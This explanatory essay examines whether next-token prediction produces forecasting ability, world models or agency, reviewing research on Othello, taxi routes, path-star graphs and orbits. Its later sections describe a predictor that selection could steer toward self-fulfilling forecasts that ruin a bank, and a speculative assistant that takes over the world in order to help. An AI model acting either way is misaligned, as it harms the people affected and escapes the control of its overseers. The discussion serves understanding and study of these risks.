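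A forecast can require too much computation even when the information is complete. Suppose someone publishes the full rules and starting positions of a simulated economy with a million traders. These determine the price of wheat after a simulated year, but there may be no faster way to find it than to run the simulation step by step. A network that does a fixed amount of computation per token can't do this within one token. It can do more if it first writes out intermediate steps, as reasoning models do, and still more if it can run a program. Better hardware and algorithms can make more of these forecasts feasible, but they can't make a fair coin toss predictable.

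Nobody knows all the rules that govern a real war or election, or its exact starting conditions, so missing information will usually limit a forecaster before a lack of computing power does.

### How little events weigh in the loss

Even where foresight is possible, the average loss is a bad way to detect it. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token news report is the first to reveal the outcome of a vote. One model gives that token a probability of 50%, and a better forecaster gives it 80%. The better forecaster's loss on this token is lower by ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47 nats, which reduces its average loss over the report by only 0.0005 nats per token.

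A model could reduce its total loss just as much without any foresight by slightly raising the probability it assigns to each of the other 999 tokens, for example from 30% to 30.014%. Getting slightly better at predicting commas and stock phrases would be enough.

The calculation also overstates the benefit of foresight, because it covers only a case where the likelier outcome happened. If 80% is the true probability, the better forecaster has the higher loss in the other 20% of cases, and its expected advantage is 0.19 nats per report. Most documents don't break any news. If one in a hundred did, and all were the same length, the better forecasts would lower the average loss by about 0.000002 nats per token. Two models could easily have the same average loss to three decimal places while one was a much better forecaster.

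The loss on the outcome token still affects training, as the undiscovered disease pattern would. But to find out whether a network has learned to forecast, researchers must score its predictions of events separately.

### Recalling an outcome and forecasting it

Scoring the outcome tokens separately doesn't measure foresight if the model has already trained on text that reveals the outcome. Most text that mentions an event's outcome dates from after the event, and developers usually shuffle the documents, so a model may train on a history of an election before it trains on the report from election night.

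Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, use the question of who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The answer was Yulia Svyrydenko. Suppose a training set contains a hundred articles that name her as the new prime minister, and a network needs to see the name five times to remember it. The first five give it some reason to work out who was likely to get the job, but in the other ninety-five it can use its memory. Those five are also a random selection, so they may be profiles written months later, with details about her time in office that make the name easy to guess.

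Even in those first five articles, the training step doesn't separate the two skills, because it changes the weights in whatever way makes the name more likely. The network could store the fact that Svyrydenko became prime minister, or it could learn how parliaments choose prime ministers, and only the latter helps it predict the next appointment. It may well learn some of both, since a person would also learn what usually happens by reading about many past appointments.

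Developers normally check that a model hasn't simply memorised its training text by measuring its loss on held-out documents, which it hasn't trained on. If they pick these documents at random from the same period as the training text, the training set will still contain other documents about the same events. A model can therefore get a low loss on news reports it has never seen without being able to forecast anything.

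Using events after the knowledge cutoff avoids this problem, and Chandak and colleagues use them to train and test models on forecasting. They had a language model turn about 250,000 news articles into some 50,000 questions, and used reinforcement learning to reward accurate answers with well-calibrated probabilities. The starting models, from the Qwen3 family, have no official cutoff date and gave inconsistent dates when asked. The researchers therefore trained only on questions from articles published up to April 2025, when the models came out, and tested on questions from May to August.

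They also had to keep the answers from leaking in other ways. They used fixed monthly news archives because search engines can show articles updated after the question's date. They had another model look for hints in the generated questions that gave away the answers, and rewrite them. When they left the hints in, training made the model worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for shortcuts. This was reinforcement learning on explicit questions, so it isn't direct evidence about pretraining, but it shows that a training task meant to teach forecasting can fail when the answer is available in some easier way, as it usually is in shuffled text.

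Pretraining in date order would remove some of the hindsight, but the first reports of an event would still be a small part of what is written about it. Separate experiments measure how much later knowledge leaks into models supposedly trained only on older text.

### Room above human skill

These limits apply to people as well. Neither people nor machines can predict a fair coin, and both have the same trouble with next month's weather. Superhuman foresight only requires doing better than the best people, and human forecasters may be far from the limit. Chandak and colleagues write that predictability in social systems has a limit, but that nobody yet knows where it is. They point out that some people consistently forecast better than others, which means most people fall short of what is possible. A language model could also read far more than any person and update its forecasts faster.

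This reply is right about chance and chaos. Computer models already give useful weather forecasts within the horizon that chaos allows, and a person looking at the sky can't match them several days ahead. The reply is probably right about computation too, where machines have the advantage. On Twitter, Martin and colleagues' model did better than an earlier one with an R² of 0.34, so that can't have been the limit there.

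The room for improvement on human forecasts seems to vary greatly with the question. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams with thousands of variables did little better than a model using four, though a better method might still find more in the same data. The case for superhuman foresight is weakest when the model lacks information that some people have. A model that has read everything public may know more about a hundred countries than any one person does, and still predict one country's policy less accurately than an official there who has seen the draft decree. Whether the model counts as superhuman then depends on whether we compare it with forecasters who read the same public text or with the people making the decisions.

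## Whether a predictor is an agent

Forecasting what will happen, predicting what would follow from an action, and choosing actions for their effects are separate abilities, and only the last makes a system an agent. For example, a model might forecast a policy as well as an official who has seen the draft decree. The official may also be able to change the policy, but the model can't, and it may be unable to predict what would happen if someone else did.

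### Forecasts, interventions and choices

Suppose a hospital's records show which patients got a drug and which patients died, but not how ill anyone was on arrival. Half the patients are severely ill and half mildly ill. Doctors give the drug to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. The drug cuts the death rate from 40% to 30% in severe cases and from 4% to 3% in mild ones.

In the records, 27.3% of treated patients die, compared with only 7.6% of untreated patients. A perfect predictor of these records gives those probabilities. But if doctors concluded that the drug kills people and stopped using it, the hospital's death rate would rise from about 17.5% to 22%. Giving the drug to everyone would lower it to 16.5%. The predictor's probabilities are correct for the patients whom doctors chose to treat, but they don't measure the drug's effect.

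Someone who knows the 16.5% and 22% figures still has to decide what to do with them. Given the same numbers, a doctor would prescribe the drug and a poisoner would withhold it. Choosing requires a goal and a step that picks the action that serves it.

Zhu's *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the same distinctions formally. A passive model learns how observations follow one another, an action-conditioned model learns how the environment responds to actions, and a policy selects actions given a task. Zhu also notes that next-token prediction can train all of these implicitly, depending on what comes next in the text. A model has to predict a consequence to continue "She turned the key and the engine" and an action to continue "She wanted to get home, so she".

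Unlike the hospital's records, some text also reports experiments. To predict the results of a randomised trial of the drug, a model has to predict fewer deaths in the treated group, so training rewards some knowledge of what actions cause. But most descriptions of actions have the same flaw as the records, because people usually act for reasons that also affect the outcome. When a model continues "so she" with a sensible action, it predicts what a person would do, which is different from wanting to get home.

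### Simulators and predictors

Early writers on AI safety mostly imagined agents that pursue a built-in goal, genies that carry out orders, and oracles that answer questions. In 2022 a writer known as janus argued that base models are instead simulators. Scott Alexander explained the idea in 2023 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The network continues a text as the laws of physics carry a scene forward, without aiming for a particular ending. The text may contain a character with goals, such as Darth Vader, but the goals belong to the character, and the next prompt can produce a character who wants the opposite.

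This view explains an odd episode that Alexander retells. A user asked a model a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. In janus's terms, the model first continued a text about the question, then continued a text about a super-smart AI.

Alexander also contrasted a pure predictor with a person whose job was to predict the wording of an old manuscript. The person might call the librarian at Oxford and ask. A language model could perhaps explain how to make such a call, but it only outputs probabilities for the next word. Alexander expected this to stay true however good the predictions became.

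Yudkowsky ends *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* by rejecting the word "simulator" for these models. He imagines a person making up the nonsense phrase "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo", and a mind that can give "mongo" a 20% chance after hearing the first three words. He guesses that this mind would do most of its work figuring out exactly who is talking, and little of it simulating the speaker. He compares this to predicting how to chip a flint handaxe, which a person doesn't do mostly by behaving like a handaxe. On this view, a model may think quite unlike any of the characters it produces.

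Janus's simulator is a learned rule for how text continues, and such a rule could include all the inference Yudkowsky describes, so the two positions are closer than they sound. They differ on what we can infer from a well-behaved character. The character is the thing to study if the network only continues text, but if an unfamiliar kind of mind is producing the character, the character's good behavior is weak evidence about that mind. However, Yudkowsky's argument is about how difficult the training task is, and neither position shows that a base model chooses words for their effects on the world.

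Alexander's 2026 post, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, argues that the name of a training task doesn't determine what kind of thing the training produces. Evolution optimised people for reproduction, but nobody doing a math problem is thinking about reproduction, and a monk can use the same brain to take a vow of celibacy. He also describes Anthropic's work on how Claude predicts line breaks. The model represents the relevant counts as helical curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves. Training on prediction produced this mechanism, but nobody could have guessed it from the phrase "next-token predictor".

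He aims this at people who say that models merely predict. It also counts against his own confident claim, three years earlier, that better prediction would never bring agency, at least if he based that claim on the label. A better reason to doubt that pretraining makes agents is that the training text is fixed in advance, so the model's probabilities can't change the next word, and training never rewards an output for its consequences. The analogy with evolution fails here because evolution did select organisms by the consequences of their behavior. A network might still pick up goals as a by-product of predicting people who have them, though the training objective doesn't require it.

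### An agent needs a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The proof assumes that the agent can fully observe the environment, which has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that every state can be reached from every other.

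Write *P*ₛₛ′(*a*) for the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. Suppose that for every goal with up to *n* sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible. Then an observer who sees only which actions the agent picks for which goals can work out an estimate *P̂* that satisfies

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

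The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. Its goal is to push the closed door 100 times and have it open either at most *k* times or more than *k* times, and its first move commits it to one of the two. It can't affect how often the door opens, so a competent robot commits to whichever is more likely. It chooses "more than *k*" when *k* is 50 and "at most *k*" when *k* is 90. An observer who tries every *k* finds that the robot switches near 70, and can infer that the door opens on about 70% of pushes even though the robot never stated a probability.

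A goal like this has 201 sub-goals. At that depth, the bound puts the estimate within 0.046 of the truth for a perfect agent, and within 0.065 for one that succeeds only half as often as it could. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that the agent can't fully observe.

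The result requires goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that the choices of an agent concerned only with the very next state may reveal nothing about the probabilities. Next-token prediction is also a one-step task, but this limit doesn't apply to it, because a language model outputs its probabilities directly and no one has to infer from its choices that it has a model of text.

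The theorem that general agents contain world models does not imply that a good enough world model is an agent. A printed table of every *P*ₛₛ′(*a*) is a perfect world model, but it takes no actions. Richens and colleagues describe planning as a process that takes a world model and a goal and produces a policy. The model is only one of the inputs, and a system with goals and an excellent model could still plan badly. They also mention proposals to build passive oracles, which are essentially world models, to avoid the dangers of agents.

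A text predictor may be further from agency than the table is. The theorem's world model predicts what would follow from each action, but the perfect predictor of hospital records doesn't predict what would follow from giving even one drug.

Still, although prediction doesn't make a system an agent, it could in practice provide most of what is needed to build one. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model makes it possible to work out good policies for any well-defined goal without further experience of the environment. For example, someone who knows what the drug does only has to add the goal "minimise deaths" and compare two numbers.

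The theorem is more useful for foresight when it is applied from agent to predictor. If a system reliably achieves long and varied goals, it must be able to predict its environment, at least for common events. It may still predict rare events poorly. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the error bound for a perfect agent at the same depth is 0.003, three times the probability itself. An agent could therefore run a warehouse well and know almost nothing about how often warehouses burn down.

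### How far ahead models prepare

Looking inside networks gives better evidence about planning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", internal features representing "rabbit" became active before the model had written any of the second line, which then ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the line ended in "habit". When they inserted the concept "green", the model wrote a line that led up to that word. The features therefore influenced how the model wrote the line.

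Claude 3.5 Haiku plans in a real but modest sense, since it selects a word and then writes towards that word. This doesn't show that training on prediction alone produced the skill, because the model had also gone through post-training.

Pretraining can reward some preparation, even though it can't reward influence. When a network processes a token, it leaves internal results that it can use at later tokens, so the loss on those later tokens helps shape the earlier computation. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares two explanations for why these results are useful later. In pre-caching, the network computes something it doesn't need for the next token because it will help with later ones. With breadcrumbs, it computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to help with later ones too.

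They separated the two by training "myopic" networks, in which the loss at one token could not adjust the computation at earlier tokens. They first built an artificial task in which the network sometimes had to add up the sines of ten earlier numbers, which was only feasible if it had computed each sine in advance. The ordinary network learned to do this, but the myopic one did not. In one version of the task, the ordinary network's loss was 0.003 and the myopic network's was 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero.

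On ordinary text, myopic training did nearly as well as normal training. A small GPT-2 network reached a loss of 3.28 nats with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier tokens scored 5.33, so myopic training kept about 94% of the benefit of having context. This favours the breadcrumbs explanation for a network of this size. Wu and colleagues also tested models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and found that pre-caching mattered more as the models grew. Today's models are far larger, so the GPT-2 result is a poor guide to them.

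Later work suggests that larger models haven't simply replaced breadcrumbs with planning. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) used a linear map to read tokens up to five places ahead from Google's Gemma 2 model. The map relied less on pre-cached features than on features that served the immediate prediction, which is evidence against pre-caching as the reason such maps work.

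How far ahead a model prepares seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a network's computation before its first output token contains about the tokens it later writes. In text generated from a formal grammar, where local rules largely determine the next token, that computation contained information mainly about the next few tokens. In path-finding problems, where a wrong first step can lead to a dead end, it also contained a good deal of information about much later tokens.

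The known cases of planning cover a few tokens, a line of verse or a route through a small puzzle. A network could plan across an entire novel and still not be an agent in the relevant sense, if the plan only concerned which words come next.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A predictor can affect the world without planning anything if people act on its predictions. Suppose a news service publishes an AI's forecast of the chance that a weak bank will fail. If the forecast is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 20% chance of failing. If it is 50% or above, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 98%. Forecasts of 20% and 98% would then both be perfectly calibrated.

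Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave this problem a general form in 2020 under the name performative prediction. Let *θ* stand for the model's settings, *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of outcomes once people have reacted to its forecasts, and ℓ for the loss. A model *θ*\* is performatively stable if

$$\theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta^*)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

That is, no other settings would better predict the outcomes that *θ*\* brings about. This makes *θ*\* a fixed point, because retraining on those outcomes leads back to the same model. The bank has two fixed points, at 20% and 98%.

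Forecasting 20% has an average loss of 0.50 nats, because the outcome remains uncertain, while forecasting 98% has an average loss of only 0.10. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss after counting its own effect on outcomes. Here, the performatively optimal model announces 98% and ruins the bank.

Whether a real system would do this depends on how people train it. If they repeatedly refit the model to what happened, a forecast that starts at 40% will move to 20% and stay there. But if they deploy many versions and keep the one with the lowest loss, they will select the version that causes bank runs, even though nobody wanted one. The model doesn't need to represent the idea of causing anything for this to happen. In Abram Demski's 2019 story about a machine called the Predict-O-Matic, the machine's makers ask it only for accurate predictions,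 and then have to consider whether it will learn to make self-fulfilling ones.

*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* connects the simulator view with predictive processing, the theory that the brain works by minimising its prediction error. The simulator corresponds to the brain's generative model of the world, and the training loss to the prediction error. Active inference extends the theory by adding that an organism can also reduce its error by acting, as when someone who expects to be warm puts on a coat. A base model in training can't do this, because its outputs don't affect the text it has to predict. Published model outputs create a weak feedback loop, because some end up in the training text of later models. But each later model is still only fitted to the text as it stands, so this resembles refitting the bank forecast more than selecting among many versions.

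### Training that rewards results

Reinforcement learning closes the loop deliberately. In pretraining, each step raises the probability of a token that somebody else wrote. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model writes an output *y* in response to a prompt *x*, something scores the result with a reward *R*, and the weights move in the direction

$$R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \ln q_\theta(y \mid x)$$

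where *q* is the probability the model gave to its own output. If a model writes a program and the program passes its tests, this makes every token of the attempt more likely, including an early decision to read a file before editing it. Training now favours that decision because of what it led to many tokens later, which comes much closer to choosing actions for their effects.

In his 2023 post, Alexander interpreted reinforcement learning from human feedback differently. He thought it left the model a simulator and only fixed which character it played, usually a helpful assistant. This didn't entirely reassure him, because the character could be a dangerous agent. An assistant devoted to helping people might try to take over the world to help them more effectively, whether or not they wanted help. This reading fits training that rewards a pleasant manner better than it fits training that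 rewards a working program, where success depends on what the output does. But both readings can be partly right, because reinforcement learning starts from a base model trained on text about millions of people pursuing goals.

The source of the reward matters more than the use of reinforcement learning. Chandak and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train forecasters on events that were already over, so the models were rewarded for accuracy and had nothing to gain from influencing events. If a developer instead published a model's live forecasts and rewarded it for how they turned out, the model would be in the same position as the bank forecaster, and announcing 98% would earn it the higher reward.

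## Experiments in small worlds where the right answer is known

It is hard to tell whether a network trained on web text has learned to model the world, because nobody knows the true process that produced the text. So researchers build small worlds. They choose a process they fully understand, such as a board game or a street map, generate a huge number of sequences from it, and train a network from scratch to predict the next token. Then they check whether the network has recovered the process.

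The simplest check is whether the network's predictions obey the rules on sequences it hasn't trained on. Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses the network's internal activations to predict something that never appeared in the sequences, such as which squares of a board are occupied. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it. In the better experiments, researchers therefore also edit the activations and check whether the network's predictions change to match.

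These experiments test the learning step of the argument. A single result is enough to show that next-token training can produce more than surface statistics, or that a low loss doesn't guarantee a world model. But we can't infer from it how often models trained on the web succeed or fail in the same way. The small worlds also have fixed rules and a state that researchers know exactly, whereas nobody can write down the full state of a country before an election or a war.

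### A board inside the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a string of tile names, such as "D6", with no indication that the tiles formed a board or that C4 and B4 are neighbours.

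In games it hadn't seen, the network's top guess was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorising, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each tile as empty, black or white from the activations. The best probe was wrong on 1.7% of tiles, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Finally, they edited the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, and found that this could steer the network's predictions towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

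Linear probes had error rates above 20% in this experiment, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found linear representations in the same network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

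A world model lowers the loss far more in Othello than on web text. Suppose a position has ten legal moves, all equally likely, and thirty empty tiles. A network that tracks the board can reach a loss of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, while one that tracks only which tiles are empty has a loss of ln 30, or 3.40 nats. Tracking the board therefore lowers the loss by 1.10 nats on a single token, and it helps at almost every move. In the earlier example of a news report on a vote, much better foresight lowered the loss by 0.0005 nats per token.

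The network also learned only what the data contained. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg point out that its training rewarded legal moves, not winning ones. It could identify the legal moves, but its training did not reward learning which player was likely to win.

### Beliefs about hidden states

The moves in an Othello game determine the board, but a forecaster usually has to infer the state of the world from partial evidence. Researchers study this kind of inference with hidden Markov processes, which move at random between hidden states and produce a visible symbol at each step. Corielli's sequence, in which the digits either alternate or come from coin tosses, has two hidden states.

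The best predictor of such a process tracks a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. With two hidden states, this is a single number, such as the 90% in Corielli's example. With three, it is a point in a triangle, and each new symbol moves the point according to Bayes' rule. For some processes, the reachable points form a fractal.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) looked for this fractal inside networks trained to predict the symbols. The residual stream is the set of activations that each layer reads and adds to. A linear projection of these activations onto a plane closely resembled the predicted fractal. This is encouraging for forecasting because the networks had learned to represent degrees of uncertainty about something they never saw directly.

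However, next-token training doesn't guarantee a belief state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, define one as a summary *b*ₜ of the text so far that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X_{t+1:T}) \mid b_t\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X_{t+1:T}) \mid X_{1:t}\big]$$

for every bounded function *f* of the remaining tokens. The summary has to be as good as the full text for predicting everything that follows, including events many tokens away. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens whenever it needs them, so nothing forces it to keep such a summary at each step.

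### Playing better than the players

A model that imitates chess players can sometimes beat all of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a transformer on game transcripts and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the dataset. They also proved that sampling at a low temperature can produce this effect. If *q*(*a*) is the probability that the model gives to move *a*, then at temperature *T* it plays the move with probability

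$$q_T(a) = \frac{q(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b q(b)^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts the players would. Lower temperatures make it play the most popular moves more often.

Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the rest split evenly among six mistakes. A perfect predictor assigns a probability of 40% to the best move and 10% to each mistake. If it samples at a temperature of 1, it plays the best move 40% of the time, like the average player. At a temperature of 0.5 it plays the best move 73% of the time, and at 0.25, 98% of the time.

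This amounts to a majority vote, which can be more accurate than even the best voter. For example, three players might each be reliable in two phases of the game and blunder in the third, with a different weak phase for each. In every phase, two of the three players would find the right move, so the majority would be right throughout the game.

The vote works only if the best move is also the most popular one. If 60% of players fall for the same trap and 40% avoid it, a temperature of 0.5 raises the model's chance of falling for it to 69%. A vote also can't find a move that none of the players would consider. The chess result therefore shows that a model can outdo the people it learned from, but this mechanism removes their scattered errors and gives no reason to expect insight that all of them lacked.

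Sampling at a low temperature also improves a model's choices, but not its probabilities. If a party has a 70% chance of winning an election and the model assigns it that probability, a very low temperature makes the model predict a win every time, which is the best single guess but overstates the party's chances.

### A taxi model that got lost on detours

A model can almost always predict a valid next token while representing very little about the world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a variant of Connect Four. The board has seven columns of 1,000 slots, and the players keep dropping discs until it is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 uses no information about the state of the board, but the move it predicts is legal in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full.

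Vafa and colleagues also prove that a model recovers the rules completely if, after every possible sequence, it allows exactly the legal next tokens. But the Connect Four example shows that a model can come very close to this standard and still be far from recovering the rules. So they tested whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state, and different continuations after sequences that lead to different states.

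The researchers applied these tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The predicted turns were legal nearly 100% of the time, and the models usually found the shortest route. But the street map implied by their outputs included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers crossing above other streets. When the researchers forced the taxis to take detours, the models often failed to find a route.

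Later work suggests that a model can have a map without the ability to use it. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of a taxi model trained on random walks through the city. At 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's location from the activations at least 90% of the time. When they edited the activations to move the taxi to another intersection, the model chose the right turn for the new position in 93% of cases. When they used random intersections as a control, it did so in only 8%.

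This model's internal map was good, but the model sometimes lost track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activation, so when the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for a different intersection can become stronger. This happens mostly when a taxi has already made many turns and is still far from its destination, a situation that accounts for 0.1% of positions in the training data and 5.4% in one of the tests. In the hardest detour test, which forced the least likely legal turn three-quarters of the time, the model completed 63.1% of rides. This rose to 71.9% when Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, so losing track of the position explains some of the failures.

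The training data mattered more than the repair did. A network of the same size trained on slightly varied shortest routes completed only 0.2% of the rides, and 17.1% of its intersections passed the test, compared with 99.6% in the other model. The original finding that the map was incoherent seems right for models like this one. Sensible routes are poor training data for learning a city because they leave out most of what a driver could do. Much of the web may have a similar gap, since people write far more about what happened than about what would have happened otherwise.

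Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, found a similar gap in planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. In the larger block-stacking puzzle, two standard transformers learned to judge which actions were possible in sequences of up to 50 actions, and judged more than 99% of the training sequences correctly. On sequences of up to 200 actions, one judged only 24% entirely correctly and the other 36%. The researchers then inferred the puzzles' rules from the networks' answers on short sequences. An ordinary planning program using these rules solved every test problem in four of the five kinds of puzzle, and 98% in the other.

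The networks therefore contained rules that they couldn't apply reliably over long sequences. But they had more help than a text predictor gets, because the training data labelled each action as possible or impossible, and special tokens gave information about the starting and final states.

### Orbits without Newton's law

An experiment on simulated planets closely resembles the earlier example of the astronomer's journal. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer that predicted planets' positions very accurately. They then gave it a small amount of new information about the forces on the planets and tested how it extrapolated. If the model had learned Newton's mechanics, its force predictions should have followed his law of gravity. Instead, the formula that best fitted them made no physical sense.

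*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how positions were turned into tokens. The orbit model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so the network had to learn from the data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It learned this only roughly, and in its internal map a circular orbit became four blurry clouds of points. Gravity depends on distance, which a network can't work out reliably from a map like that.

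Liu and colleagues then trained new models on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the past positions so that small errors wouldn't build up. When a model was given the previous 100 positions, they could read the parameters of the orbit's ellipse from its activations with an R² of about 0.998, and the force with an R² of about 0.9. When a model was given only the last two positions, they could read the force better than the ellipse, with an R² of 0.999 for the force. The first model had learned something like Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, and the second had learned something like Newton's explanation of them in terms of force.

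The Keplerian model made better predictions, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two. It would also predict the entries in Brahe's journal very well. So training a model for predictive accuracy can favour a good description over the underlying law.

If a passing star knocked a planet off its ellipse, a curve fitted to the old orbit would no longer predict the planet's path, though Newton's law would still hold. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model that has learned the underlying mechanism could handle situations so unlike its training data. If they are right, a predictor that has learned only the usual patterns of politics could forecast ordinary elections well but fail after a revolution.

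### A shortcut that hides the planning step

The path-star task shows how next-token training can fail even when the text contains everything needed for a perfect prediction. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) uses a graph with several arms extending from a central node. The model gets a list of the connections, along with the start (always the centre) and the goal (the end of one arm). It must then write the path from start to goal.

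Suppose there are five arms, the start is node 7, the goal is node 88, and the correct path is 7, 12, 45, 3, 88. A solver can't tell which arm to take from the connections out of node 7, but can find it by working backwards from 88, which connects to 3, which connects to 45, which connects to 12. The first step must therefore be 12.

During training, though, the network predicts each token after seeing the correct tokens before it, a method called teacher forcing. When it predicts 45, it has already seen 12, so it only needs to look up which node comes after 12. It can find 3 and then 88 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around it.

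The lookup doesn't work for the first step, because five nodes come after 7. That step requires the network to trace the whole arm back from the goal. Predicting the later tokens could have helped it learn to do this, but they provide no training signal once the lookup has brought their loss to zero. The only remaining signal comes from the first step, where, as with reversing a hash, a network that has learned half of the trace guesses no better than one that has learned none of it.

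A network stuck at this point gives each arm a 20% chance. Its loss is ln 5, or 1.61 nats, on the first step and zero on the other three, an average of 0.40. Its top guess is right for 80% of tokens when it sees the correct path so far. But when it has to write the path on its own, it picks an arm at random and follows it to the end, so it reaches the goal only 20% of the time. The entropy floor is zero because the graph determines the answer. More data of the same kind may not help, because the cheat works on any amount of it.

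*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) discusses a method that hides the correct earlier tokens during training. The method helped, but not consistently, so the result supports the explanation but is not conclusive.

Much of the path-star task's difficulty comes from the order of the tokens. If the training text gave the path backwards from the goal, every step would be a simple lookup. News reports have the harder order, because they usually begin with the outcome and then explain it. Forecasting usually rewards partial knowledge more than the path-star task does, since even a vague idea of who is likely to win lowers the loss. But the task shows that a network can fail to learn a prediction even when the objective rewards it and the text contains the information needed to make it.

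### Training on more than the next token

If predicting one token at a time encourages shortcuts, an obvious remedy is to make the network predict several. In multi-token prediction, the loss adds up the errors on the next *K* tokens, all predicted from the same point in the text:

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln q(x_{t+k} \mid x_{\le t})$$

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, found that training a network to predict several tokens ahead makes its internal states more similar for situations that lead to the same future. This training can also teach the network invalid routes to that future. They trained a tiny model on two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. Predicting two steps ahead also strengthened the link from A to D, which never appeared in the data, because D leads to E as well.

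In a larger random graph, predicting four tokens instead of one raised the average probability of such an illegal shortcut from 0.0027% to 0.0104%. Tying the predictions to the network's later internal states reduced that probability to 0.0063%. On the taxi task, with forced detours at 1% of turns, the combined method raised the share of successful rides from 69.2% to 73.3%.

Teoh and colleagues' method, next-latent prediction, keeps the ordinary next-token loss and also trains the network to predict its next internal state from its current state and the next token. They prove that if the network makes both predictions perfectly, each internal state must be a belief state, which means it contains enough information to work out the probability of every possible continuation. This is done one token at a time, using the current state to get the probabilities of the next token, then using that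 state and a chosen token to get the next state.

The method solved nearly all path-star problems at every size tested, and none of the other training methods did. It raised accuracy from 33.1% to 58.7% in Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. On the taxi task with random detours, it raised the share of valid routes from 85% to 95%.

On web text, however, the benefit nearly disappeared. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web pages. Average accuracy on a set of standard tests was 58.82% with ordinary training and 59.21% with the best version of their method. That version's perplexity was slightly worse, though, at 10.88 instead of 10.52, a difference of 0.034 nats per token. They suggest that larger models might benefit more. Models may also learn much of what the extra task teaches from web text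 alone, or the standard tests may not require much planning. Whatever the reason, a flaw that makes a model fail in a small world may matter much less on the web.

### Connecting facts that training kept apart

A forecaster also has to work out what a new fact implies for everything else. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) tests a basic form of this skill. One of its worlds has 1,024 states and two actions, left and right, which undo each other. If going left from state 2 leads to state 1, going right from state 1 must lead to state 2. The researchers left 5% of such transitions out of the training data, all of which followed from the ones that remained.

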